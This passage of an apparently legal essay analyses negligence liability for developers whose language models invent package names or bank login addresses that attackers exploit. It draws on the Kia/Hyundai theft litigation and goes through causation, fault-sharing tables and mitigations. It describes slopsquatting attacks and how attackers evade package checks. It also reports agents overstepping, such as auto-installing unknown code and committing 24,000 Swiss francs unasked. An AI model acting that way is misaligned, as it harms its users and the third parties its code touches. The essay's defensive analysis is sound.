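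The New York Court of Appeals accepted the question on 16 September 2025 in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025), and was still admitting briefs from outside organisations on 12 March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business association that had filed one of those briefs, lists the case as settled on 3 April. The court apparently never answered the question, so New York law on this point remains open.

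### Settlements and repairs

The carmakers settled with several groups. Selna approved a $145 million settlement with car owners in October 2024. Two of the owners objected that it paid too little and appealed.

In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia settled with the attorneys general of 36 states. They agreed to fit immobilizers to all future cars sold in the United States and to offer owners of the affected cars a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Owners have one year from the date of the companies' notice to get the repair. The carmakers estimated that the repairs could cost more than $500 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). The cash payments were much smaller, at $4.5 million for owners and $4.5 million for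 the states' investigation costs, and the companies made no further admission of liability, according to the Daily Journal's *Kia, Hyundai agree to $9M multistate settlement over theft technology* (2025).

Owners who already had the software update can also get the sleeve. Fortune (2025) reported that a man at Ellison's news conference said thieves had taken his car nine times, seven of them after the update.

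The cities settled as well. Kansas City will put its share into an existing violence-prevention fund, according to *Kansas City, Missouri, to use Hyundai, Kia settlement proceeds for violence prevention* (Brooks, 2026). According to local news coverage quoted in *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026), the city's settlement is part of a nationwide agreement, and the city did not disclose the amount.

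Several hundred insurers continued their own lawsuit to recover more than $1 billion in theft claims. Selna had allowed it to proceed in November 2023, finding it plausible that the lack of anti-theft devices on 14.3 million cars made thefts foreseeable (Insurance Journal, 2023). A first test trial, between one insurer and Hyundai, was due in May 2026, and the Central District of California's calendar (2026) lists the second day of a jury trial on 13 May.

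The settlements show that lawsuits can lead to large-scale repairs without a final ruling on duty. But the settlements are not precedents, and companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid bad publicity and the cost of a trial. A developer's lawyers could fairly say that no court has made Kia or Hyundai pay a city's costs.

### Where a duty would stop

The Chamber of Commerce urged New York's court to reject the idea that foreseeability alone creates a duty to protect against crime. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also backed the carmakers in *Brief for the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Appellants*, by Shapiro and Ketcham.

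The main worry is that foreseeability alone puts no limit on who owes a duty. Nearly every useful product helps some criminals, and its maker knows this. A ladder company can foresee burglaries, and a phone company can foresee fraudulent calls. If that knowledge created a duty, both companies would owe one to every victim and would in effect become unpaid insurers against crime. They might win most of the lawsuits by showing that they had been careful, but only after paying for a defense. A finding of no duty lets a judge dismiss such claims at the start.

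A duty to prevent every foreseeable crime would be broader for developers of language models than for makers of ladders, because models have so many more uses. A developer can foresee that someone will use its model to write a threatening message, plan a theft or flatter a victim into sending money. If the duty covered all of these, it would be hard to say what a careful developer should do.

The cities replied that they wanted the carmakers to design the cars with care while the cars were still in the carmakers' hands and "before car thieves ever come into the picture", not to control thieves. Selna had already called the fear of unlimited liability misplaced because the claims concerned particular circumstances, in which the carmakers had left out anti-theft technology and cities had paid for the thefts that followed. The National Association of Counties' page *City of Buffalo et al. v.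 Kia/Hyundai* defends the lawsuits as a way for local governments to hold companies to account when they endanger public safety. Ellison told MPR News (2025) that the courts had punished the thieves, but not the companies that had "created the conditions" for the thefts.

The cities' reply is convincing, but only because the duty it describes requires more than foreseeability. The company's own product must also have a specific flaw that makes a specific crime easier. The ladder company has no such duty, since a ladder isn't flawed just because a burglar can climb it. A developer would not have to prevent every crime involving its model, but it would have to take reasonable care over names that the model repeatedly invents and that attackers can register.

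That limit restricts the kinds of claims but not the number of plaintiffs. One invented package name could affect hundreds of firms, each with thousands of customers. New York's judges might still find the number of potential plaintiffs too large, as they did in *Hamilton*.

### Where the comparison with cars holds

The carmakers knew that they had left out immobilizers. A developer knows that its model invents names, and it can find the most frequent ones at little cost, as Churilov's sampling showed. The model often invents the name in the installation case, so such a search would probably have found it. If a model had produced a name only once, the developer could reasonably say that it had no way of knowing about it.

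The car theft method was public, and so is slopsquatting, which researchers have described since 2023, before it had a name. But the carmakers also had decades of evidence that thieves steal cars and that immobilizers prevent many thefts. A developer has much less evidence of actual attacks, since Churilov found only one confirmed case. This gap might not defeat a duty in Wisconsin, where duty depends on whether harm is foreseeable, not on whether it is common. It could matter more in a state that weighs the size of the risk.

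The comparison is weakest on whether a fix was available. The cities could point to other carmakers, and even to Kia's and Hyundai's own cars in other countries, as proof that a tested solution existed. The retailer has no such benchmark, because all five of Churilov's models had similar error rates and no developer clearly fell behind the rest. A court could still find the whole industry careless, but the plaintiff would need other evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

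A developer that runs its model on its own servers, like the one in the login case, is less able than a carmaker to argue that the danger had left its control. Kia could not change a car it had sold unless the owner brought it to a dealer, but the developer can add a safeguard overnight for every user. The argument is stronger when people download the model and run it themselves.

### Information and strangers

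Unlike a car, a model's answer is information, and American courts are cautious about holding people liable for careless statements, because a statement can reach an unlimited number of people and because free speech is at stake. Under section 552 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions can be liable for the financial losses of those who justifiably rely on it, but only if they belong to the limited group it meant to inform.

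This rule would treat the victims differently. The consumer in the login case asked the chatbot a question and relied on the answer, so he or she was someone the developer meant to inform. But looking up a bank's login page may not count as a business transaction, and relying on a chatbot for it may not have been justifiable. The retailer's customers never saw the package name or relied on it, so section 552 gives them no claim.

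The customers could answer that the installation case isn't really about information, because the agent installed the package itself, without anyone reading the name and deciding to trust it. That makes the agent more like a malfunctioning machine than a book with a mistake in it. If a court agreed, the customers could argue for an ordinary duty of care, as the cities did. They would then face the objection that they are strangers to both the developer and the tool maker. The tool maker might owe them a duty too, since it built an agent that installs unknown code without asking.

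In Wisconsin, it would not matter that the customers were strangers to the developer, as long as the theft of their data was a foreseeable result of running hostile code inside an online shop, but in New York it might be decisive. The developer is linked to the customers through the tool maker, the agent and the retailer, a chain that resembles the one in *Hamilton*. The chain is much shorter in the login case, because the developer's own chatbot gave the false address directly to the consumer who lost the money.

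## When the attacker's crime or the user's carelessness shifts the blame

A developer that owes a duty of care can still argue that someone else caused the loss. In both running cases, a criminal acted after the model gave its answer. In the installation case, the retailer had also let an agent install unchecked code. The third premise of the argument for liability is that the attacker's crime doesn't excuse the developer. The user's carelessness raises a similar question.

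### Two kinds of cause

A plaintiff must prove both factual and proximate cause. To meet the but-for test for factual cause, the plaintiff must show that the loss would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness.

The result depends on which precaution the plaintiff says was missing. Suppose the retailer argues that the developer should have sampled its model and blocked the names that kept coming up. The agent's log records which name the model supplied, and an expert can sample the same model to see how often that name recurs. If it recurs often, a blocklist would probably have prevented the theft, unless the model would then have produced another invented name that the attacker also held.

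A retailer without a log would have difficulty proving that a fix would have prevented the error. A blocklist limited to the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invent would have stopped fewer than half of these errors, so the average alone can't establish that it would probably have stopped this one. The name might also have come from a file in the retailer's own project, as react-codeshift did for many programmers, in which case correcting the model's tendency to invent it might have made no difference.

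A loss can have several factual causes. If a blocklist at the developer would have stopped the theft, and so would a check by the tool maker, both omissions pass the but-for test, and neither company can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

But-for causes go back indefinitely. The theft would not have happened if the programmer had never been born, but that does not make the programmer's parents liable. The proximate cause requirement limits which of these causes can lead to liability.

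### When a crime breaks the chain

Under section 448 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime is normally a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. The exception is when the defendant knew or should have known that the opportunity was likely to arise and that someone might take it. Under section 449, if the likelihood of another person's act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless, that act does not protect the defendant from liability, whether it was innocent, careless or criminal.

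The Restatement (Third) replaces these rules with a single idea. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, and section 34 applies the same limit when an independent act, such as a crime, also contributed. In the Restatement's illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because it might go off, and the broken toe didn't result from that risk, so the hunter isn't liable for it. If the child had shot someone, the hunter could not have blamed the child. Like the Restatement's sections on duty, these two sections would apply to stolen data or savings only by analogy.

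A security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't use the burglar as an excuse, because burglars are the reason for locking warehouses. This reasoning fits invented package names unusually well, because an unregistered name does almost no harm and the main reason to guard against it is that an attacker might register it. A developer that took no precautions can't use the attack as an excuse if a careful developer would have guarded against it. If a careful developer would have ignored so small a risk, the developer wasn't careless, and the claim fails without any discussion of superseding causes.

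The third premise therefore depends heavily on the fourth, that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions. A developer's lawyers would do better to stress how few attacks researchers have confirmed than to argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation.

Some crimes would still fall outside the risk. Suppose the attacker sells the retailer's customer list, and a buyer uses it to find a former partner's new address and assaults her. Fraud against customers is a normal result of data theft, but a jury might think an assault is too different from that. Not all courts follow the newer Restatement. New York's judges ask whether the intervening act was extraordinary or far removed from the defendant's conduct, which leaves more room for argument.

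A user's carelessness rarely breaks the chain of causation. Programmers who install what a coding assistant recommends are using the product as intended, and consumers ask for a login address in order to use it. Their carelessness can reduce the damages they recover, but it would probably have to be extreme to excuse the developer altogether. Installing a package after reading a notice that it contained malware would come close.

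### How exactly the developer must foresee the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable often depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody could have predicted that a particular attacker would register a particular name on a particular Tuesday and rob a particular shop, but nearly any harm involving software is foreseeable if it is described only as software causing harm.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects that when AI agents injure people, plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms, while developers will stress the peculiar chain of events. American courts ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail because the type of injury, the sequence of events or the victim was unforeseeable. But judges have found some strange sequences foreseeable. In one of Abungu's examples, a collision derailed a railway engine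 and sent it around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash, and the court held that the passenger's injury was foreseeable.

The newer Restatement's test depends on what made the conduct careless, which suggests that the description's level of detail should match the danger the missing precaution would have addressed. Here, that danger is that an attacker registers a name the model keeps giving out and harms people who follow the model. The attacker's identity and the date don't matter, since a blocklist works the same way whoever the attacker is. If the name recurs often, the developer could even have known exactly what it was.

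Abungu is mainly concerned with errors that are much harder to predict. Developers may say that they could not have foreseen an agent's mistake because nobody understands how the model reaches its decisions. Abungu replies that developers chose designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, and should not benefit from that choice. Abungu proposes that, when deciding whether there was a duty of care, courts treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction as a foreseeable kind of harm. Juries would still decide carelessness and proximate cause on the facts.

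That proposal would not directly help either victim in the running cases, because Abungu limits it to personal injury and excludes purely economic losses. The victims also need it less, because a developer can discover that its model repeats a false name without understanding why, just as a carmaker can count brake failures before it finds the fault.

Abungu leaves proximate cause to juries, but two juries could reach opposite results on the same facts. Abungu mentions scholars who want more guidance at this stage. Gabriel Weil, for example, would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unforeseeable.

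### Why foreseeability does not divide the fault

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that a general description can help to establish a duty, but argues that it can't divide fault among several parties. If the developer, the tool maker and the user could all foresee that agents sometimes go wrong, foreseeability alone is no reason to blame one more than another. Yao also argues that a developer can't predict which hallucination a model will produce in response to a new request. That is true of many errors, but much less so of the recurring names that Spracklen and Churilov measured.

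Yao would instead have courts study the agent's log to find the step that caused the harm. They would then ask whether a person set the overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful step, whether that step fell within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one that affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation.

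One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Because the agent chose how to pursue the man's goal, Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not responsible for the contractor's careless methods. Yao would look first to the companies that let the agent make such commitments.

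The programmer in the installation case is in much the same position, because they asked for a new feature in the shop and left the choice of package to the agent. Yao's approach would move responsibility from the programmer to the developer or the tool maker. It offers less guidance on how to divide responsibility between those two, and none of Yao's four cases involves an outside criminal who exploits the error. The log can show who decided what, but a court would still have to judge what each company should have done.

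Legal scholars disagree about whether even this much is possible. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that human and machine contributions can become so entangled that strict or no-fault compensation should replace the search for causes. Two weeks later, in *Operational Agency* (2026), they proposed a more conservative method, a graph that traces responsibility among developers, companies that adapt a model, companies that deploy it, and users. The graph suits the installation case better because a single name passes from the model to the agent to the registry, and a complete log would record each step.

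### When a user manipulates the model

The chain of causation is easier to break when a user deliberately defeats a model's safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses this mainly under British law, where a new act that breaks the chain is called a *novus actus interveniens*. A developer might use this defense when someone jailbreaks its model to commit a crime. Krook would make the developer prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that its safeguards were adequate. Otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them, so Krook would reserve the defense for sophisticated attacks.

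Neither running case involves a jailbreak, since the programmer and the consumer asked ordinary questions, so a developer can't say that someone forced its model to misbehave. Krook's condition about safeguards is still relevant because, like section 449, it rests on the reasoning that a company shouldn't escape liability by pointing to an attack it carelessly failed to prevent.

Requiring the developer to identify the wrongdoer would be harder to justify in the installation case, where nobody doubts that a crime took place, even if the police never find the criminal. The attacker's absence matters more in deciding who pays.

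### Helping a wrongdoer is a different claim

Technology companies have won important cases about other people's crimes, and a developer would probably cite them. Most of these cases concern aiding and abetting, which is liability for knowingly helping someone else do wrong, rather than negligence, which is liability for one's own carelessness.

The US Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* on 18 May 2023. Relatives of Nawras Alassaf sued several social media companies after a member of ISIS killed him in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub. They relied on a federal statute that makes people liable for aiding an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their platforms to recruit and raise money, yet failed to remove those supporters.

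The court ruled unanimously for the companies. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarises aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the companies would be liable only if they had helped with the attack itself, not just with ISIS's activities in general. The companies had treated ISIS supporters like their other billion-plus users and at most "stood back and watched".

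Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, claiming that they aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. A federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, blocks most lawsuits against gun manufacturers over criminal misuse, but makes an exception for some knowing violations of gun laws. On 5 June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, the US Supreme Court held 9–0 that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, so the statute barred the lawsuit, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

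*S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) excerpts Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which contrasts the gun manufacturers with a mail-order pharmacy convicted in the 1940s. The average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, offered him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, although the authorities had warned it about lawbreaking doctors. The pharmacy had joined in his crime, but a merchant does not join in its customers' crimes by selling to everyone on the same terms, even if it knows that some of them will misuse its goods.

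A developer that fails to block a name its model invented is in a very different position from the pharmacy. It gains nothing from the theft, does not know the attacker and does not want the attack to succeed, so an aiding-and-abetting claim against it would almost certainly fail.

But neither ruling decides whether such a developer was negligent. The gun statute left Mexico no ordinary negligence claim, and the justices did not consider one, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out. They also did not decide the arguments about proximate cause, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. No similar statute protects AI developers as a group.

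In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled similarly on copyright in *Cox v. Sony*, reversing a billion-dollar verdict against an internet provider that had kept serving customers it knew were infringing (Crouch, 2026, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*). A provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored for it, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

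If a researcher tells the developer that a particular name now leads to malware and the developer does nothing for a month, the developer probably hasn't aided the crime, because it still hasn't joined the attacker's plan. But the warning could be very damaging in a negligence case, because the developer knew exactly which name was dangerous.

### Rules for sharing a loss

Most American states use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault and reduces the plaintiff's compensation by their share. In some states, even a plaintiff who was 90% at fault recovers the remaining 10%. In many others, a plaintiff recovers nothing once their share reaches 50% or, in some of those states, exceeds it. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, keep the old rule that any carelessness by the plaintiff generally defeats a negligence claim.

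A separate rule decides who bears the loss when one wrongdoer is missing or can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the victim bears the loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant, who can then ask the others to contribute, so the remaining defendants bear the loss. Many states mix the two rules. California, for instance, keeps joint liability for economic losses but not for pain and suffering.

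These rules don't specify what percentages a jury should assign. Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on the party that could have avoided them most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to avoid them. Courts don't treat this as a binding rule, but it is a useful guide for comparing the parties in the installation case.

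### Dividing the loss in the installation case

Suppose the customers lose $1 million in total, and a court has found that the careless parties owed them a duty and that the law allows compensation for the loss. No court is known to have divided a loss of this kind, so the percentages here are illustrative.

The attacker gets 50% of the responsibility. The attacker is by far the most to blame and could have avoided the harm by not committing a crime. But an attacker whom nobody can find has little reason to fear a lawsuit, so assigning the attacker a share does little to prevent the next theft.

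The developer can protect everyone who uses its model by searching for false names once per release, which costs little. But the developer doesn't control what the agent does with a name, so it gets 15% of the blame.

The tool maker chose to let its agent install packages without asking. The tool maker can check each package when it is installed, whichever model or document the name came from. It is therefore the careless party best placed to prevent the harm in this version of the case, and it gets 20% of the blame.

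The registry could protect the users of every model by reserving a name, but it did not invent the name or recommend the package. Section 230, a federal law that often protects websites from liability for what others publish on them, might also shield it. Its share is zero, although ignoring a report about this particular package would be a reason to raise it.

The retailer, as the employer, let an agent install code where that code could reach customer data. It could have required a human check, as Softjourn did, so it gets 10% of the blame. The programmer, who is the user, made an ordinary request and never saw the name, and gets 5%. The customers did nothing wrong. Employers answer for their employees' carelessness at work, so the retailer pays its own share and the programmer's.

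| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, never found | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Tool maker | 20% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Developer | 15% | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Retailer, including the programmer | 15% | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Registry | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Loss left with the customers | 0% | $500,000 | $0 |

The last column assumes that all three companies can pay and that they divide the attacker's half in proportion to their own shares. If the tool maker were a bankrupt start-up, the developer and the retailer would pay $500,000 each. A wealthy developer may therefore have more to fear from joint liability than from a large share of the blame.

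Several liability has the odd effect that the worse the attacker's crime looks to the jury, the less the careless companies pay, even though their fault was failing to guard against that crime. The Restatement's volume on apportionment avoids this in section 14. Under that section, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also cover the wrongdoer's share. The customers would argue that the developer is such a defendant. The developer would answer that it is unfair for a party with 15% of the fault to risk paying for everything. That objection is serious, but the alternative leaves half the loss with people who were not at fault.

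The retailer could recover less of its own losses because it was partly to blame. If it also lost $1 million, it would get $350,000 from the tool maker and the developer under several liability. Under joint and several liability, it could get up to $850,000, its full loss minus its own 15% share, although some states would make it bear part of the attacker's share too. In Maryland or Virginia, its carelessness could defeat its negligence claim entirely. Its contract with the tool maker might also cap what it can recover, but that contract would not normally bind its customers.

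### Warnings, automatic installation and open weights

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives the programmer very little help because it doesn't identify which package to distrust, and the agent in the installation case gave no opportunity to check. A warning that the package is three weeks old and has almost no downloads, followed by a request for approval, is far more useful. If the programmer approved the package anyway, much of the blame would move to the retailer. Similarly, Yao considers a lawyer who ignores a clear instruction to verify citations more to blame for false ones than a lawyer whose software presented them as genuine.

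A warning to the programmer doesn't reduce the customers' claim, because they never saw it. It only changes how the companies divide the damages. It can matter much more to the retailer's own claim. Suppose the warning raises the retailer's share of the fault to 35%, with 10% for the developer, 5% for the tool maker and 50% for the attacker. If the jury counts the attacker's share, the retailer is below the usual cut-off and recovers something. If state law compares only the careless parties, the retailer's share becomes 70%, and it would recover nothing in many states.

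If the tool installed the package automatically because that was the tool maker's default, nobody at the retailer had a real chance to stop it, so the tool maker can hardly blame the programmer for not looking. Nor could the tool maker rely on the agent's autonomy as a standalone defense in California, where, as Yao explains, a statute called AB 316 denies that defense to companies that develop, modify or use an AI system.

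If the tool normally asks for approval and the programmer turned that step off, Yao thinks the choice can increase the programmer's share of the blame, provided it was informed and specific. Yao does not think it should excuse every high-risk act that follows. A programmer who lets the tool install packages automatically has not obviously agreed to let it install one that appeared last week under a name no established project uses.

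Open weights make the developer's responsibility harder to judge. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets others run and alter the model on their own machines, and can't add safeguards to those copies later. Another company may also have retrained the model so heavily that the false name is no longer the original developer's error. Abungu would let juries consider this, and Krook points to a comparable rule in American product liability, under which the plaintiff must show that nobody substantially altered the product after its sale.

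The developer could still have sampled the model before releasing it. An expert can run the original and altered versions on the same requests. If both give the false name, the alteration probably didn't create the error. If only the altered version does, most of the developer's share of the blame should pass to whoever retrained the model.

The next table shows how these facts could change the customers' $1 million claim under joint and several liability. In every row, the attacker has 50% of the fault and pays nothing. In the last row, the tool maker retrained the model, and the original model gives the false name less often.

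| Situation | Developer pays | Tool maker pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent installs without asking, by default | $300,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Programmer turned off the approval step | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Programmer approved after a specific warning | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Open-weight model retrained by the tool maker | $100,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |

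In the login case, no separate tool maker shares the loss. Suppose the consumer lost $40,000, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the fraudster, 25% on the developer and 15% on the consumer for not checking the address against a bank card or statement. If the fraudster has disappeared, the consumer would recover $10,000 from the developer under several liability and up to $34,000 under joint and several liability.

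## What a careful developer could do, and what it would cost

The developer in the installation case pays part of the loss only if it was careless, and its carelessness is the fourth premise of the argument for liability. To prove this breach of duty, the customers would have to name a precaution and persuade a jury that a careful company would have taken it.

### Comparing cost and risk

American courts often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker and sunk. The man her owner employed to stay aboard had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless, Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities:

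B < P × L

A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and barges often broke loose.

The formula compares the burden of one more precaution with the additional harm it would prevent. L includes everyone's losses, not just the plaintiff's, and P depends on what the company knew or could have learned before the accident. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) lists the same three factors but doesn't require juries to do arithmetic. Critics object that the formula lets a company harm people whenever prevention costs more than the harm. That objection is more serious for deaths than for stolen money, which compensation can replace.

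### The installation case in numbers

The developer could sample each release of its model for invented package names and block the ones that recur. Churilov paid $427 at list prices for about 40,000 answers from Google's model. At that rate, asking every question ten times for each of four annual releases would cost about $17,000 a year. If the developer budgets $20,000 for sampling and $180,000 for an engineer to maintain the list, B is $200,000 a year.

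Suppose also that the blocklist prevents half of the attacks and that the average compromised machine causes a loss of $20,000. The retailer and its customers lost far more, $2 million if each side lost $1 million, but most programmers' machines don't give access to a shop's customer data. The precaution pays for itself if attackers would otherwise compromise at least this many machines a year:

B ÷ (share prevented × loss per machine) = $200,000 ÷ (0.5 × $20,000) = 20

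The break-even number changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even number of machines a year |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Average loss is $2,000 | 200 |
| Average loss is $200,000 | 2 |
| Every loss is as large as the retailer's case, $2 million | 0.2, or one every five years |
| Blocklist prevents 10% of attacks | 100 |
| Blocklist prevents 90% of attacks | 11 |
| Precaution costs $2 million a year | 200 |
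| Developer automates the list and pays only for sampling, $20,000 | 2 |

The number of machines attackers would compromise is harder to estimate. Suppose users and agents choose a new package on the model's advice 50 million times a year, and 4% of the names are invented, close to the rates Churilov measured. They would then try to install an invented name a million times every six months. In about that time, one of Churilov's 2,282 names became confirmed malware. If the attempts were spread evenly, each name would receive about 440 of them, and a malicious package that stayed up for ten days would receive about 24. At two such packages a year, attackers would compromise about 48 machines, more than twice the break-even number.

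This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is too low if attackers choose the most common names, or if some of the 22 packages that Churilov did not inspect are malicious. It is too high if everyday requests rarely lead to invented names. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found, after allowing for packages that have two names, that modern coding models invented almost no packages on ordinary programming tasks. The 50 million figure is also a guess, but the developer could replace it with a count from its own records, and the customers' lawyers could demand that count in a lawsuit.

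A single popular package name could be enough for an attacker. Lanyado's harmless test package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. If a model caused even one in a hundred of those downloads, an attacker who had registered that name would have reached 300 machines.

A developer that never samples its model is therefore in a weak position, since sampling costs $20,000 a year and is worth it if it prevents one average loss. The developer could more easily defend not spending $2 million. In the login case, where the consumer lost $40,000, a $200,000 safeguard that stops half of such frauds breaks even if ten accounts a year would otherwise be emptied.

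### Checking that a package exists

The most common advice is to check that a package exists in the registry before installing it. Tool makers and developers who run their own tools can build this check into their agents, and it takes almost no time or money.

The check also does very little against an attack, since it passes any name that an attacker has already registered. It helps mainly before then, when it can stop a false name from being copied into instructions and public code, where an attacker might later exploit it.

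The check also raises false alarms. Schipper looked up the 34 package names that his coding agents proposed in a month. The only one missing from the registries was a tool he had written himself and never published. His script also mistakenly collected three ordinary English words as package names, and the registry had a package for each. The sample is tiny, but a programmer who sees only false alarms will soon ignore the check.

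A lookup service can do better by keeping its own list of names that models invent. Rubino gave ten models 30 such names in *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*. Depending on the model, they accepted 0–87% of the names without the service and 0–3% with it. But the test promotes the service. It also used names already known to be false, so it doesn't show how well the service handles a name that nobody has recorded.

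A stricter method prevents the model from writing an invented name at all. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's output for the start of an installation command. From that point, it blocks any next fragment that could not lead to a name on an approved list, and it lets the name end only when it matches an entry in full. It does not change the rest of the answer.

In tests on five small open models, the rate of invented package names fell to zero; one model's rate had been 11.6%. The models' scores on a standard coding test did not change, and the average answer took between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds longer. However, Liu and colleagues tested only one kind of installation command in a chat, not coding agents or the files in which projects list the packages they need.

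The result of zero also depends on the list. If the list is a fresh copy of everything on PyPI, it will include the attacker's package. A developer could use an older copy, or one limited to established packages, but then the model couldn't recommend anything new. The method could also steer the model from an invented name to a real package that does something else. Only a company that controls how the model picks its words can use the method, which usually means the developer or a tool maker that runs an open-weight model itself.

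### Checking what kind of package it is

Since a package's existence proves so little, a tool can look at its history. Hillah and colleagues use a package's age, number of releases, author and description to estimate the probability that something is wrong. On requests for obscure or invented libraries, their method raised ten warnings that a registry check did not raise. All ten were about two real packages, which the method gave a probability of about 30%. They don't claim that either package is malicious. A 30% probability is too low to justify blocking a package, but high enough for an agent to stop and ask its user.

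Raj and Sahu built a similar check into a coding agent. If a package looked suspicious, the agent had a small model try again and, if that failed, sent the request to a larger one. The agent's final code passed the check for 76% of 300 prompts, many of them designed to provoke errors. Using the larger model helped little, because it came from the same family and failed on about 84% of the requests that the smaller one had failed on.

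An attacker can prepare for these checks. Raj and Sahu's detector took 82% of its signal from a package's maintainers and GitHub link, and anyone can add a link. A package's age is harder to fake, but an attacker can wait. Since September 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, has let users refuse releases younger than a chosen age, which gives others time to find malware. The attacker in the installation case registered the name weeks before the theft, so a one-week limit would not have stopped the agent.

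### Searching before fetching

An agent can search the web for a project before fetching it. Spira and colleagues analysed 1,381 runs in which the coding tool Cursor CLI produced an address for a GitHub project. The address was right in 93.4% of the runs with a search and in 0.9% of those without one. Searching was left to the model, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

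This safeguard is unreliable when the model can skip the search, as a small test shows. Spira and colleagues compared two releases of Cursor CLI, running the same model, on requests for one project, with three phrasings tried 20 times each. The older release gave a false address in 65–75% of runs. When the user asked the newer release to "clone" (copy) the project, it searched in 95% of runs and the false addresses fell to 5.6%. But when the user asked it to print the command for cloning the project, it searched in only 10% of runs, and 90% of the addresses were false. The two releases may have differed in other ways, so the fall to 5.6% doesn't measure the effect of searching alone.

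Other models showed the opposite pattern. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never searched and was always wrong when asked to clone this project, but it always searched and was always right when asked what the command was. A developer or tool maker that tested only one phrasing could therefore wrongly believe it had solved the problem.

Spira and colleagues recommend making the tool search before it can fetch anything. This is mainly a job for the tool maker, since a developer can train a model to search but can't control every program built on it. If each search costs one cent, covering all 50 million package choices would cost $500,000 a year. The tool maker could reduce that by searching only for packages that aren't on a list of well-known ones.

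Searching can also turn up the wrong result. One project in the tests had a name so easily confused with others that Cursor CLI gave a false address about half the time with some models, even though it searched. On ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw's skills, English searches for three skills documented in Chinese ranked the researchers' own lookalikes first and left the originals out of the top ten.

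When a consumer asks for a bank's login page, the chatbot could check the address against American regulators' directories of insured banks and credit unions, which include web addresses. If it found no match, it could tell the consumer to look at a bank card or statement instead. This would be better than relying on a general web search, which can return a forged page. Perplexity, for example, returned a forged Wells Fargo page. A fraudster can register a web address in minutes but can't add a bank to a regulator's directory. Package registries don't offer this protection, because anyone can add a package.

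### Retraining the model

A developer can also train the model to stop inventing names, though early attempts damaged the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that cut the rate of invented names to as low as 2.66% but lowered one model's score on a coding test from 72.6% to 45.7%.

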